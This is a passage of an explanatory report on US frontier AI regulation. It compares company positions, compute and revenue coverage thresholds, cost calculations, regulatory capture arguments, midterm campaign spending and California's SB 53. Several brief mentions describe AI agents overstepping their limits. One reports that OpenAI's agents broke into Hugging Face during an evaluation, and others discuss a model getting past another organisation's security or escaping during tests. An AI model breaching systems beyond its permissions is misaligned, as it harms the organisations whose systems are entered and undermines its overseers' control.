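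OpenAI wanted a full federal framework, once in place, to displace state laws on "the same frontier safety risks". States could still regulate other matters, such as youth protection and AI's environmental effects. Without a federal threshold, it's impossible to tell what would happen to a start-up that has light duties under California law. Anthropic's draft bill leaves the same uncertainty.

In *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, published on thezvi, Mowshowitz wrote that OpenAI had not been candid about the full scope of the problem, but that the blueprint exceeded his expectations "a lot". He added that much depended on the details of implementation, which include the coverage rule.

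### "The handful of well-resourced laboratories"

OpenAI asked for federal regulation more urgently on 9 September 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, called for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" and wanted Congress to act before it adjourned. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, said the requirements should apply to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories developing the most capable systems". He would exempt start-ups, small developers and researchers working far from the frontier. OpenAI again did not propose a numerical threshold.

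The terms "capability-based" and "handful" may conflict. A capability threshold can be fixed, for instance at the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon. One company might reach it in 2026 and twenty by 2029, and the law would then cover all twenty. The threshold can instead be relative, so that the law always covers the few most capable models, but it would then stop covering a dangerous model as soon as several more capable ones appeared.

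Lehane wrote that dangerous capabilities would not stay within a few frontier laboratories, and that models from around the world, including open ones, would increasingly approach the frontier of 2026. If he is right, a fixed threshold will eventually cover far more than a handful of companies, including some small ones. The phrase "well-resourced" suggests that OpenAI would exclude the small ones, but a law could do that only with a second test based on money or computing power.

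The best defence of Lehane's wording is that new dangers usually appear at the frontier first. The leading laboratories can afford the tests, and their findings can help everyone prepare before cheaper models catch up. He also said that obligations should be proportionate to capabilities and risks, which leaves room for lighter duties on less capable models. But a rule that covers only a handful of developers is a complete answer to catastrophic risk only if society uses that time well.

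OpenAI's position on incidents had changed more clearly since June. The blueprint would have required companies to report critical safety incidents "involving deployed models", which could have missed the Hugging Face break-in because it happened during an evaluation. In September Lehane wanted developers to notify victims promptly when a model under development or evaluation got past another organisation's security without permission and materially accessed, altered or destroyed its protected systems or confidential information. This would extend coverage to what companies do before release, whatever threshold Congress picks.

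OpenAI wanted states to keep legislating until Congress acted. Lehane called this strategy "reverse federalism", a term he had also used in July in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). States would converge on common safeguards, which Congress would then make national law. In September he said OpenAI supported all three state frontier laws, and he endorsed four more California bills. One of them, AB 1864, would regulate companies that sell synthetic genes or the machines that make them. This could help prevent an AI-assisted biological attack without setting any threshold for AI developers.

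The plan is coherent, but it is awkward for a company that asked in 2025 for relief from state laws. Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not previously endorsed some of the four bills, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities. The September post doesn't repeat the request for preemption, but it refers readers to the blueprint that contains it.

OpenAI also backed mandatory independent audits of AI models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*, which connects the endorsement to the FRONTIER Act. This is good evidence that OpenAI accepts outside review, but not that it chose, or even liked, the bill's revenue and spending figures.

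### Google and the question of who is responsible

Google put more emphasis on dividing responsibility between the company that builds a model and the company that uses it. In its March 2025 comments to the White House on the AI Action Plan, it asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. It also argued that whoever controls a step in building or using an AI system should be responsible for that step.

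Suppose a hospital uses a general-purpose model to decide which patients a doctor sees first. The hospital knows its patients, writes the instructions and can watch for mistakes, while the model's developer may not know that the system exists. If the law made the developer responsible for every use, the developer might have to forbid useful ones, and the hospital would have less reason to be careful.

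The argument is weaker for the dangers that frontier legislation addresses. A hospital can't discover whether a model would help a terrorist make a pathogen, and it can't stop spies from stealing the weights. If a model escapes during its developer's own tests, there is no outside user to blame. In these cases the developer controls the relevant step, so Google's principle supports putting duties on developers.

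Under this principle, Congress would still need a threshold for size or danger to decide which developers to cover, because a company that trains a small model controls its training just as fully as Google does. The principle matters more to Google as a seller of AI to other businesses, because it affects what Google owes when a customer's product goes wrong.

### Meta and open weights

In its letter on SB 1047, Meta warned that the bill would endanger the open-source models that small businesses use. A federal law requiring developers to monitor or switch off every copy of a model would raise the same concern, because it would effectively ban open release.

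Lehane, whose company mostly sells access to closed models, accepted that a customer may need an open model it can run on its own machines for reasons of security, sovereignty or data residency. He wrote that most open models compete "on cost, control, and latency" rather than at the frontier, and that frontier policy should not become "open-weights policy by another name".

If most open models are behind the frontier, they don't need an exemption from a frontier law, because the threshold already excludes them. An exemption matters only once an open model reaches the frontier. A mistake would also be hardest to correct then, because outsiders can remove the model's safeguards and nobody can recall the copies.

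Meta's concern is therefore a better argument for changing the duties than the coverage. Congress could require the developer of an open frontier model to test it before release, including after deliberately trying to remove its safeguards, without requiring the developer to monitor every later use. SB 1047 partly took this approach by limiting its shutdown duty to models the developer still controlled.

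### Microsoft, xAI and voluntary testing

Microsoft's rules for its own models show one way to apply a capability test without fully evaluating every model. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), Microsoft monitors its most capable models for leading indicators of high-risk abilities and assesses a model more deeply if it observes any. Less capable models stay under Microsoft's ordinary AI policies.

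A law could use the same two steps, but someone outside the company would have to check the first. Otherwise a developer could avoid the deeper assessment by choosing indicators that rarely trigger it. Microsoft adopted this framework for itself, and the framework is neither a request to Congress nor a withdrawal of the company's 2023 support for licensing.

Elon Musk of xAI supported SB 1047 without asking for different coverage. In 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft made federal testing agreements with CAISI, which said it would evaluate models before deployment, according to The Star's *US to assess new AI models before their release* (2026). Officials said the agreements built on earlier ones from the Biden administration. The agreements are some evidence of the companies' attitudes to oversight, but they bind only those companies and do not show where Congress should set a threshold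 for other developers.

Google and Meta also belong to the Computer and Communications Industry Association, which wants one national set of AI rules. In Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the association's economist estimates that displacing state AI laws would be worth about $600 billion to the federal government through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. The estimate depends on the association's own assumptions. It also covers state AI laws in general, so it is of little use for judging the cost of a few safety rules for the largest developers.

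### Who the voluntary schemes cover

On 4 August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies met officials at the White House to clear up confusion about the regulation of frontier models. Smaller developers had reason to dislike the government's voluntary approach, because those that weren't at the meeting couldn't plan for rules they weren't allowed to read. Nolan (2026) reported their discontent in the headline *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

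The public White House accord of 29 September didn't settle which companies count as frontier developers. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that it is for companies that develop and deploy frontier models. Published accounts of the one-page text mention no compute, revenue or capability threshold for a "frontier model".

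In practice the accord covers the companies that signed it. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed. Microsoft had asked for compulsory licences in 2023, but it took on no commitments under the accord because its chief executive, Satya Nadella, attended the meeting without signing. Nvidia is covered even though it is best known for making the chips that other companies use to train their models.

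The signatories left open the possibility that governments would later write these measures into law. Congress would then have to supply the missing definition, because a statute applies to companies whether or not they agree to it. An executive order issued the same day may not help. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the order told the government to propose a federal definition of "Super Intelligence" within 60 days, by 28 November, but also told agencies to use that term in place of "artificial intelligence" where the law allowed. If the definition covers everything officials used to call AI, it will include spam filters and be useless as a frontier threshold.

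### The positions compared

| Company | Latest relevant position | Coverage test | Whom it would exempt | Compulsory? | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Blueprint and policy post, June and September 2026 | Capability, with no figure | Start-ups, small developers and researchers far from the frontier | Yes | Displace those on the same risks once a federal law exists |
| Google | Comments to the White House, March 2025; accord, September 2026 | No figure in published accounts of the accord | Unclear | Accord is voluntary | Displace those on frontier models |
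| Microsoft | Support for licensing, 2023; internal framework, February 2026 | Powerful models and risky uses in 2023; capability indicators for its own models in 2026 | Less capable models, under its own framework | Licensing would have been; the framework is internal | Unclear |
| Meta | Accord, September 2026 | No figure in published accounts | Unclear | Accord is voluntary | Unclear |
| xAI | Accord, September 2026 | No figure in published accounts | Unclear | Accord is voluntary | Unclear |

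OpenAI's proposed coverage rule hardly changed between 2023 and 2026. In 2023 Altman wanted to regulate models above a capability threshold and be lenient with start-ups and researchers, and in 2026 Lehane wanted much the same. Neither gave a threshold that a legislator could put in a bill. Altman had also suggested a compute test, which was more practical, and the states adopted a version of it while OpenAI kept asking for a capability test.

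The proposed power over covered companies changed much more. The agency Altman proposed could have refused or revoked a licence, whereas under the 2026 blueprint CAISI would advise and the developer would decide. In September, Lehane returned partway to supporting stronger government power when he asked governments to agree on when development should slow or stop, but he didn't say who would enforce such an agreement. According to the Associated Press, it was still unclear in December how much oversight the companies would accept.

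Asking for licensing was also easier in 2023, when Altman meant it for future systems and no state had a frontier law. By 2026 a licensing agency could have delayed models that OpenAI was about to sell. The company may have sincerely concluded that such an agency would work badly, and the blueprint gives sensible reasons for starting with a weaker one. But those reasons concern CAISI's lack of staff and experience. Congress could fix both, and OpenAI did not propose giving CAISI the power to block releases once they were fixed.

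## Which companies does each threshold catch, and whom does that favour?

OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI have given Congress no figures for a coverage rule, so working out which companies the developers' ideas would cover has to start with Anthropic's proposals and the state laws. David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, says a threshold of 10^25 FLOP will eventually cover start-ups. He has also said that the leading laboratories want regulation because it would protect them from competitors. Whether he is right on either point depends on how much it costs to cross a threshold and which companies have crossed it.

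### The price of 10^25 and 10^26 operations

Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second during training and rents for $2 an hour. (Its advertised speed would be higher, because chips spend part of a training run waiting for data.) The cost of 10^26 operations then follows in three steps:

- 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 seconds of work for one chip.
- 2.5 × 10^11 ÷ 3,600 = about 69.4 million chip-hours.
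- 69.4 million × $2 = about $139 million.

A run of 10^25 operations costs a tenth as much, or about $14 million. A company with 25,000 of these chips would need about 116 days for the larger run and less than 12 days for the smaller one.

The assumptions are round numbers, but they roughly fit the little that developers have disclosed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates from test scores that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations to train. That would cost $50 million at the prices above, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars. This is only a loose check, because such estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

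SB 1047 and the first version of New York's RAISE Act covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The table shows how the price of computing changes which models that rule covers. It leaves out SB 1047's inflation adjustment.

| Price per chip-hour | Cost of 10^26 FLOP | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Training compute a model must exceed to be covered |
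|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $139 million | $13.9 million | 10^26 |
| $1.44 | $100 million | $10 million | 10^26 |
| $1.00 | $69 million | $6.9 million | 1.44 × 10^26 |
| $0.50 | $35 million | $3.5 million | 2.88 × 10^26 |

When chip time costs less than $1.44 an hour, the cost test determines coverage, and each further fall in price narrows it without any change to the law. Faster chips have the same effect as cheaper ones. This suits a legislature that mainly wants to spare companies with small budgets, but it is much less suitable for one worried about catastrophes, because a model doesn't become safer when it gets cheaper to train.

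SB 53 fixes its compute threshold at 10^26 operations, so as computing gets cheaper, developers with less money come under at least the law's lighter duties.

### Three invented developers

Three invented companies show how far the rules differ. Each trained its own model from scratch, and none has affiliates.

The first company is a laboratory that sells nothing, spends $1.2 billion a year on AI research and has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations. The second is a conglomerate with $50 billion in revenue, very little of it from AI, and a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations. The third has $600 million in revenue, all from AI, and a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations. At $2 a chip-hour, the models cost about $278 million, $42 million and $28 million to train, respectively.

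| Developer | SB 1047 | Anthropic's 2025 examples | SB 53 | Anthropic's 2026 scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory with no revenue | Covered | Covered, if spending alone is enough | Lighter duties | Covered |
| Conglomerate | Not covered | Large enough, but no compute figure | Not covered | Not covered, unless it spends over $1 billion a year on AI research |
| AI firm | Not covered | Large enough, but no compute figure | Not covered | Covered |

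Although the laboratory has the largest model, SB 53 imposes lighter duties on it than SB 1047 or Anthropic's 2026 scope would. SB 1047 would have imposed every duty on it until the price of a chip-hour fell to 72 cents. Its training run would then cost only $100 million, and the law would no longer cover it.

The conglomerate has no duties under SB 53 because its model is too small. If it trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, it would have all of the law's duties at once, because California counts revenue from any business. A training run of that size would cost about 0.3 percent of its annual sales. The scope Anthropic proposed in 2026 counts only revenue from AI, so the conglomerate could train a much larger model and still have no duties, as long as it spent less than $1 billion a year on AI research.

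The AI firm is the case where Anthropic's newest proposal is much stricter than California's SB 53. The firm, whose model cost $28 million to train, has no duties under SB 53 but would have all of them under Anthropic's scope. It is the company most likely to fit the complaints about Anthropic's proposal.

Without a compute figure, Anthropic's 2025 examples don't show whether the second and third cases would be covered. A compute threshold of 10^25 would have covered both companies, while a threshold of 10^26 would have covered neither.

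### How many models and companies?

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly disclosed models that it estimated had used at least 10^25 operations. It listed another 22 that it believed had used fewer but could not confidently rule out. Twelve developers made the 33 models, and OpenAI and Google made 14 of them, so the number of models above a threshold is a poor guide to how many companies a law would cover.

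Only two of the 33 had an estimate above 10^26. One was xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, which Epoch considered fairly precise. The other was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, but Epoch called that estimate speculative and thought the true number was probably between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26. Several models from OpenAI and Google had no numerical estimate, so they may have crossed the threshold too.

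When California passed SB 53 in September 2025, an outsider using Epoch's list could have named only one developer that was clearly above the law's compute threshold. Companies know their own compute totals, but a journalist or competitor who suspects a developer of ignoring the law has much weaker evidence. This undercuts one of the usual arguments for compute thresholds, that outsiders can check them.

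The number of models above 10^26 should grow quickly. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected three scenarios, which differ mainly in how much companies invest and how many of them compete near the frontier:

| Scenario | Models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 | Models above 10^26 by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | About 10 | 61 |
| Median | About 30 | 235 |
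| Aggressive | About 80 | 528 |

These projections cover only models notable enough for Epoch AI's database, and they count each new training run once, even if the developer later builds several versions from it. DeepSeek's V3 and R1, for example, count as one model because DeepSeek made R1 by training V3 further. A regulator that counted every version separately would get a higher number. Epoch AI concluded that a compute threshold would have to rise over time, or regulators would have to handle a large number of models.

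The projections don't include the number of companies responsible for these models. If developers still averaged almost three models each, as they did on the mid-2025 list, 235 models would come from about 85 companies. That is probably an overestimate, because the leading laboratories release new models often and would account for a growing share of a running total. Even half as many companies would be far more than the "handful" of laboratories OpenAI had in mind.

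The European Union already has this problem with the 10^25 threshold it has used since passing the AI Act. The people who drafted the safety chapter of its code of practice assumed that the systemic-risk duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers, according to a statement in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*. They thought the threshold might have been appropriate when it covered a handful of models but doubted that it would remain so for long. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10^25 within months. Experts and European governments had urged the European Commission to update the figure, but it had not committed to doing so. The Commission now says the threshold is under review.

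The European rules have no revenue or spending test. The scope Anthropic proposed in 2026 has both, and it would have cut the twelve developers on Epoch's list to perhaps eight. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia, ByteDance and Huawei probably meet at least one of the tests. The other four, which include the French company Mistral and the oil company Aramco, are harder to place.

### Where real companies fall

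The next table applies SB 53 and Anthropic's 2026 scope to seven developers, using each developer's largest model with an Epoch estimate by mid-2025. Most of these companies have probably trained larger models since, so the table is a better guide to how the rules work than to who is covered today.

| Developer | Largest estimated model | SB 53 | Anthropic's 2026 scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 4.6 × 10^26 | Full duties, if affiliates' revenue counts | Probably covered |
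| Anthropic | 1.5 × 10^26, speculative | Full duties, if the estimate is right | Covered |
| Mistral | 2.1 × 10^25, imprecise | No duties | Depends on its revenue and research spending |
| Nvidia | 1.8 × 10^25 | No duties | Probably covered |
| Aramco | 1.1 × 10^25, imprecise | No duties | Probably not covered |
| DeepSeek | None above 10^25 | No duties | Not covered |
| Safe Superintelligence | No disclosed model | Unclear | Unclear |

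xAI's position in 2025 depended on more than its own sales. An estimate from that year implied revenue of only about $100 million, far below California's $500 million. But Elon Musk also controls SpaceX, and SB 53 counts the revenue of companies that share a controlling owner with the developer. By June 2026, Hendrix named five developers above that figure, including xAI. Five is therefore a reasonable guess for the number of American companies with SB 53's full duties in 2026.

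Epoch's central estimate puts Mistral's best model on the list above the 10^25 threshold, but with an error of Epoch's average size, the true figure could be anywhere from just under 10^25 to 4.6 × 10^25. Even if the model is above the threshold, Anthropic's proposed scope would exempt Mistral until the company passed one of the two size tests. In Europe, Mistral's duties depend only on the model, unless the Commission moves the threshold.

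Aramco is a real company that resembles the invented conglomerate. It earns its money from oil, and its Metabrain model is barely above 10^25, on an estimate that Epoch calls imprecise. Nvidia passes Anthropic's revenue test many times over if "AI-derived" revenue includes sales of the chips that other companies use for AI. If it includes only sales of AI models and services, Nvidia's coverage would depend on its research budget.

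DeepSeek, which the California working group had cited as a small but influential developer, had no model on Epoch's list. Epoch estimated that its earlier DeepSeek-V2 took 10^24 operations to train, a tenth of the European threshold. In June 2026, thezvi reported in *AI #173* that DeepSeek had raised $7.5 billion at a valuation of $50 billion. At $2 a chip-hour, that would pay for 54 training runs of 10^26 operations, so DeepSeek can now afford to cross any of these compute thresholds. It is unclear whether it has done so, or how much revenue it has.

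Safe Superintelligence, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, resembles the invented laboratory. Epoch's list includes only disclosed models, so the company's absence from the list is weak evidence about what it has trained. If it trained a model above 10^26 and sold nothing, it would have only California's lighter duties. Under Anthropic's proposed scope, Safe Superintelligence would have the full duties if it spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research and none if it spent $900 million.

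This last result is a problem for both rules. A laboratory that keeps a powerful model to itself may be the kind that outsiders most need to hear from, and a $100 million difference in its budget is a poor guide to how dangerous the model is.

### Would a 10^25 threshold sweep in start-ups?

Sacks criticised Anthropic's draft bill on 17 October 2026, a day after the company confirmed that it was circulating it. He asked whether 10^25 FLOP was still the frontier. In his post, as reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he said some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

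The answer to his question is no. Grok-3's training compute was already 46 times the 10^25 FLOP threshold in February 2025. In Epoch's median scenario, the compute used in the largest training run grows 4.6-fold a year. If that trend has held since Grok-3, the largest run in October 2026 used nearly 6 × 10^27 FLOP, about 600 times the threshold.

A legislature might still have a good reason to choose a threshold far below the frontier. Anthropic says it based its scope on how much training a dangerous model needs, though it has published no calculation. That amount doesn't depend on how much training the best model used. If a model trained with 2 × 10^25 operations can help someone make a biological weapon, it can still do so when a model 300 times larger exists. Sacks's question would refute Anthropic only if the company had claimed that 10^25 marked the frontier.

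Sacks is right about start-ups if a threshold counts only compute. A training run of 10^25 operations costs $14 million at the prices above, which a well-funded start-up can afford. Inflection AI reported training a model with that much compute in 2023. At 50 cents a chip-hour, the same run would cost $3.5 million.

Anthropic's scope, however, also has size tests, and a company that meets either one is not a start-up in the usual sense, although some young companies have grown that large. Sacks's post suggests that the draft bill kept the 10^25 figure. His objection is serious if the bill dropped the size tests, but if it kept them, it would not cover most start-ups for now.

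His word "eventually" matters because the compute test will exclude fewer companies as computing gets cheaper. An established software company might have $2 billion in subscription revenue and an AI assistant in every product. If its accountants attribute a third of that revenue to AI, it has $667 million in AI revenue and passes the revenue test. It then needs only one model above 10^25 to be covered, which costs about $14 million today and may cost very little in a few years. Over time, whether a company of this size is covered will depend almost entirely on the revenue test.

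Anthropic's wording could cover more companies. It applies to those that "develop AI models requiring more than" 10^25 operations of training, whereas SB 53's threshold depends on how much computing the developer itself has used. Under Anthropic's wording, a software company that downloads a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations and fine-tunes it for a few thousand dollars might count as developing a model that required more than 10^25. A statute could easily exclude such companies, but it would have to do so expressly.

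"Most of Silicon Valley" is still an exaggeration, and mid-sized software businesses are more at risk than start-ups. A legislature could also fix the problem without abandoning the law, either by raising the compute threshold to 10^26, the level used in California and the FRONTIER Act, or by defining AI revenue narrowly. Under Anthropic's proposed yearly review, an agency could regularly recommend such changes.

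Anthropic has answered the general charge more often than this one. In October 2025, Sacks blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups. Its co-founder Jack Clark replied that simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups could benefit "the entire ecosystem", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He compared disclosure rules to the labels on food and medicine. He also said Anthropic would have preferred a federal standard and had backed SB 53 only because Congress was slow.

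In October 2026, Anthropic's Anthony Cimino replied on thezvi to what he saw as the four main criticisms of the draft, none of which was the burden on start-ups. By then, Anthropic was hearing mostly from people who thought the draft was too weak.

### Do the thresholds protect the companies that proposed them?

Scholars call it regulatory capture when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests instead of the public's. Newcomer's *David Sacks' Warning About Anthropic Regulatory Pleas Misses the Mark* describes the charge as it applies to AI, which is that regulation would make today's leading laboratories the government's chosen winners and leave new developers almost unable to compete with them.

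A new developer with little revenue and a modest research budget has no duties under Anthropic's 2026 scope, and at most the lighter ones under SB 53. The laboratories that asked for the rules bear the full burden. The simplest version of this argument, that Anthropic wanted to burden newcomers, therefore doesn't fit the worked cases.

But a company rarely worries most about its smallest competitors. The invented AI firm, with $600 million in revenue, could take customers from Anthropic, and it would notice the cost of compliance. Under Anthropic's framework, it would have to publish a risk report every six months, engage an independent evaluator, test its defences against intruders and protect its whole development environment from spies and disloyal staff. If all this cost $12 million a year, it would take 2 percent of the firm's revenue, but only 0.02 percent of the revenue of a $60 billion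 competitor. The annual cost would also be more than two-fifths of what the firm spent on computing to train its model.

California's law does not cover this firm, but Anthropic's proposal to lower the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 would. Someone who suspects regulatory capture would expect Anthropic to want this kind of competitor covered, and that is a fair point against the proposal. It is weaker as evidence of motive, because the lower threshold would also cover smaller models from Anthropic, and penalties under the framework would rise with a company's worldwide revenue, so the largest companies would pay the most.

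The framework's provisions on distillation would also obviously benefit the leading developers commercially. Covered developers would watch for attempts to copy their models' abilities by training other models on those models' answers, and would report the attempts to the government and to one another. This could stop a hostile state from acquiring dangerous capabilities cheaply, but it would also make it harder for low-cost competitors to catch up, and the two effects are difficult to separate.

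Sacks returned to the subject on 13 September 2026, after Amodei called for slower development and Sam Altman agreed. *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), on the conservative site Townhall, reproduces his post, in which he wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI had a "duopoly" at the frontier and could slow down without asking Washington. He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they could form a cartel, and of wanting their preferred evaluators to police competitors who were not at the frontier. He wrote that unless they slowed down on their own, people would know this was another bid for regulatory capture.

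Some of this is a better argument for a narrow law than for no law. If only two companies are at the frontier, a threshold set there would make them pay for compliance and exempt their competitors, which would put incumbents at a disadvantage. Sacks's remark about competitors behind the frontier is more telling, because it describes the invented AI firm.

Sacks's advice to slow down voluntarily is less convincing. If Anthropic slows down and Google doesn't, Anthropic loses customers and the dangerous model may arrive anyway. A rule that binds every large developer avoids this problem. Sacks partly answered this objection by arguing that caution is good business, because companies could be liable for enormous damages if a model enabled a serious cyberattack, and because customers prefer predictable products. That gives a company a reason to avoid some harms, but not necessarily harms so large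 that it couldn't pay for them.

Opponents of regulation also fear that the thresholds will change. Thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2* describes an early critic of the FRONTIER Act who accepted that the bill would not kill open-source AI but called it awful because a regulator could move the thresholds. The bill lets officials raise its compute threshold but not lower it, so they could not use that power to cover smaller models. Congress could pass a stricter law later, with or without FRONTIER.

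Illinois's SB 315 has a high threshold. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, while American Innovators Network, a group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, opposed it along with several trade associations. Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring* infers from the endorsements that the two companies did not expect compliance to be burdensome.

If that inference is right, it weakens the charge that the law shuts out competitors, because duties that cost little can't keep many of them away. But it strengthens the charge that the laboratories endorse laws that require little of them. Critics of Anthropic's draft bill made this complaint when they objected to replacing state rules with weaker federal ones. Regulatory capture can produce a law that is too weak, as well as one that is too strict for small companies, and a high coverage threshold doesn't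 prevent a law from being too weak.

Anthropic's defenders point to its record. Newcomer grants that regulation often helps incumbents, and that Facebook once asked for regulation in what seemed a calculated effort to pass its problems to legislators. But it judges Anthropic sincere because its founders were worried about AI long before they had a business to protect. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi lists the examples Amodei gave another critic, including Anthropic's support for SB 53 and export controls, its delay of a model, and its refusal to sell to companies based in China. Amodei acknowledged that a suspicious person could find an ulterior motive for each.

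A company can sincerely believe that a rule makes the public safer and also gain from it, so the worked cases are better evidence of whom a threshold favours than anyone's motives. Those cases give a mixed result. Anthropic's 2026 scope frees small start-ups even from California's lighter duties, exempts conglomerates with little AI business, and adds duties for mid-sized AI companies.

### Campaign money

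AI companies and their investors also spent heavily on the 2026 congressional elections. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates.

The first large network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and wants light federal regulation. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that the network says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife together gave $25 million, and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $12.5 million each that year.

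Public First, a rival network that favours stricter rules, followed some months later. Amodei gave it $1 million. Anthropic gave $20 million to an associated organisation, Public First Action, in February 2026, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems' AI problem*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the use of its donations on elections. That condition matters less than it appears to, because an organisation that receives money for other work can ask its remaining donors to pay for campaigns.

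Meta put $65 million into four super PACs of its own, which refunded $25 million in July and August 2026. The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (2026) cites the New York Times for these figures. Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and did not explain them.

| Source of money | Amount | Date or period |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future, raised | $125 million | July–December 2025 |
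| Leading the Future, spent | At least $54 million | Reported November 2026 |
| Public First, spent | More than $63 million | Reported November 2026 |
| Anthropic, to Public First Action | $20 million, not for elections | February 2026 |
| Meta, to its own super PACs | $40 million after refunds | Reported October 2026 |

The spending totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and Public First supplied its own figure. For comparison, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, Fairshake, spent $166 million.

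Fairshake was also the model. Public Citizen, which monitors campaign finance, studied super PACs of this kind. According to Sledge, they raise a very large fund, spend it against candidates who oppose the industry's preferred rules, and support friendly candidates in both parties. Part of their effect is that other politicians see what happened to those candidates and decide to stay out of the debate.

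The main target was Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat him in a Democratic primary for Congress in June 2026, and he lost. Public First spent $15 million to support him. Sledge's analysis of federal records puts the two networks' combined spending on the race slightly lower, at $21.3 million, out of $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries.

Nearly all the start-ups in a venture capital firm's portfolio would have fallen below the RAISE Act's original spending threshold of $100 million, so a wish to protect them from direct duties does not explain an $8 million campaign against the sponsor well. The donors may have cared more about the large laboratories they own shares in, or about the precedent any state AI law would set. In either case, a higher threshold would probably not have changed their minds.

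The spending also suggests that the incumbents do not share a single interest. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anthropic's chief executive funded opposite sides of the same race. OpenAI's staff were also divided, and after many objected to the campaign against Bores, Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

Both sides could claim success in November. Forty-one of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won, compared with ten of Public First's 17, but many of Leading the Future's candidates were in safe seats. One of the winners was Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and will be able to vote on a federal coverage rule. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost* reports that Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener. The donation came long after California settled on its $500 million threshold, so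 it can't have affected that figure.

The money did not reliably buy agreement either. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, and he then came out in favour of state AI regulation that its donors opposed. Such spending may be more effective at preventing laws. Jesse Hunt, the group's spokesman, pointed out after the election that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate. An opponent of any law therefore has to persuade only 41 senators, while a company that wants a particular threshold has to get a bill passed with that threshold still in it.

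## Did the laws adopt the developers' own safety levels?

A coverage threshold doesn't specify what covered companies must do as their models become more dangerous. Several developers had already set safety levels for this purpose, but neither California nor the sponsors of the FRONTIER Act adopted them. California instead requires each large frontier developer to publish its own capability thresholds and keep to them, which is close to what Anthropic suggested in 2024. How much this achieves depends on how easily a company can change what it has published, and Anthropic made a large change to its own policy in February 2026.

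### Three ways to use a safety level

A legislature can copy a developer's safety level into statute. California could have adopted Anthropic's CBRN-3 threshold, which covers help with biological and similar weapons, and banned companies from releasing any model that crossed it unless they had specified safeguards in place. The same threshold would then have applied to every company, and only the state could have changed it.

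A legislature can also require each developer to write, publish and follow its own safety levels. The state then enforces commitments each company chose, so two companies can lawfully treat equally dangerous models differently.

A law can also ignore the developers' levels and set its own standard. A company that followed its safety policy perfectly could still break a law against releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much stricter plan of this kind, a permanent ban on "superintelligence". According to WLRN, they define it partly as systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance. This proposed capability threshold doesn't come from any company's scale.

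SB 1047 mixed two of these approaches. The version that California's legislature passed in August 2024 required developers to have a safety framework and let them decide which capabilities called for which safeguards. But it also required them to take reasonable care and prohibited them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A developer would have gained little by setting lenient capability thresholds, because the state could have sued over the risk itself.

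### What SB 53 says about capability thresholds

Scott Wiener's draft of 8 July 2025 required developers to describe their tests and safeguards, but not to say at what point a test result should cause concern. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) called this a possible gap and cited two documents that the governor's working group had quoted.

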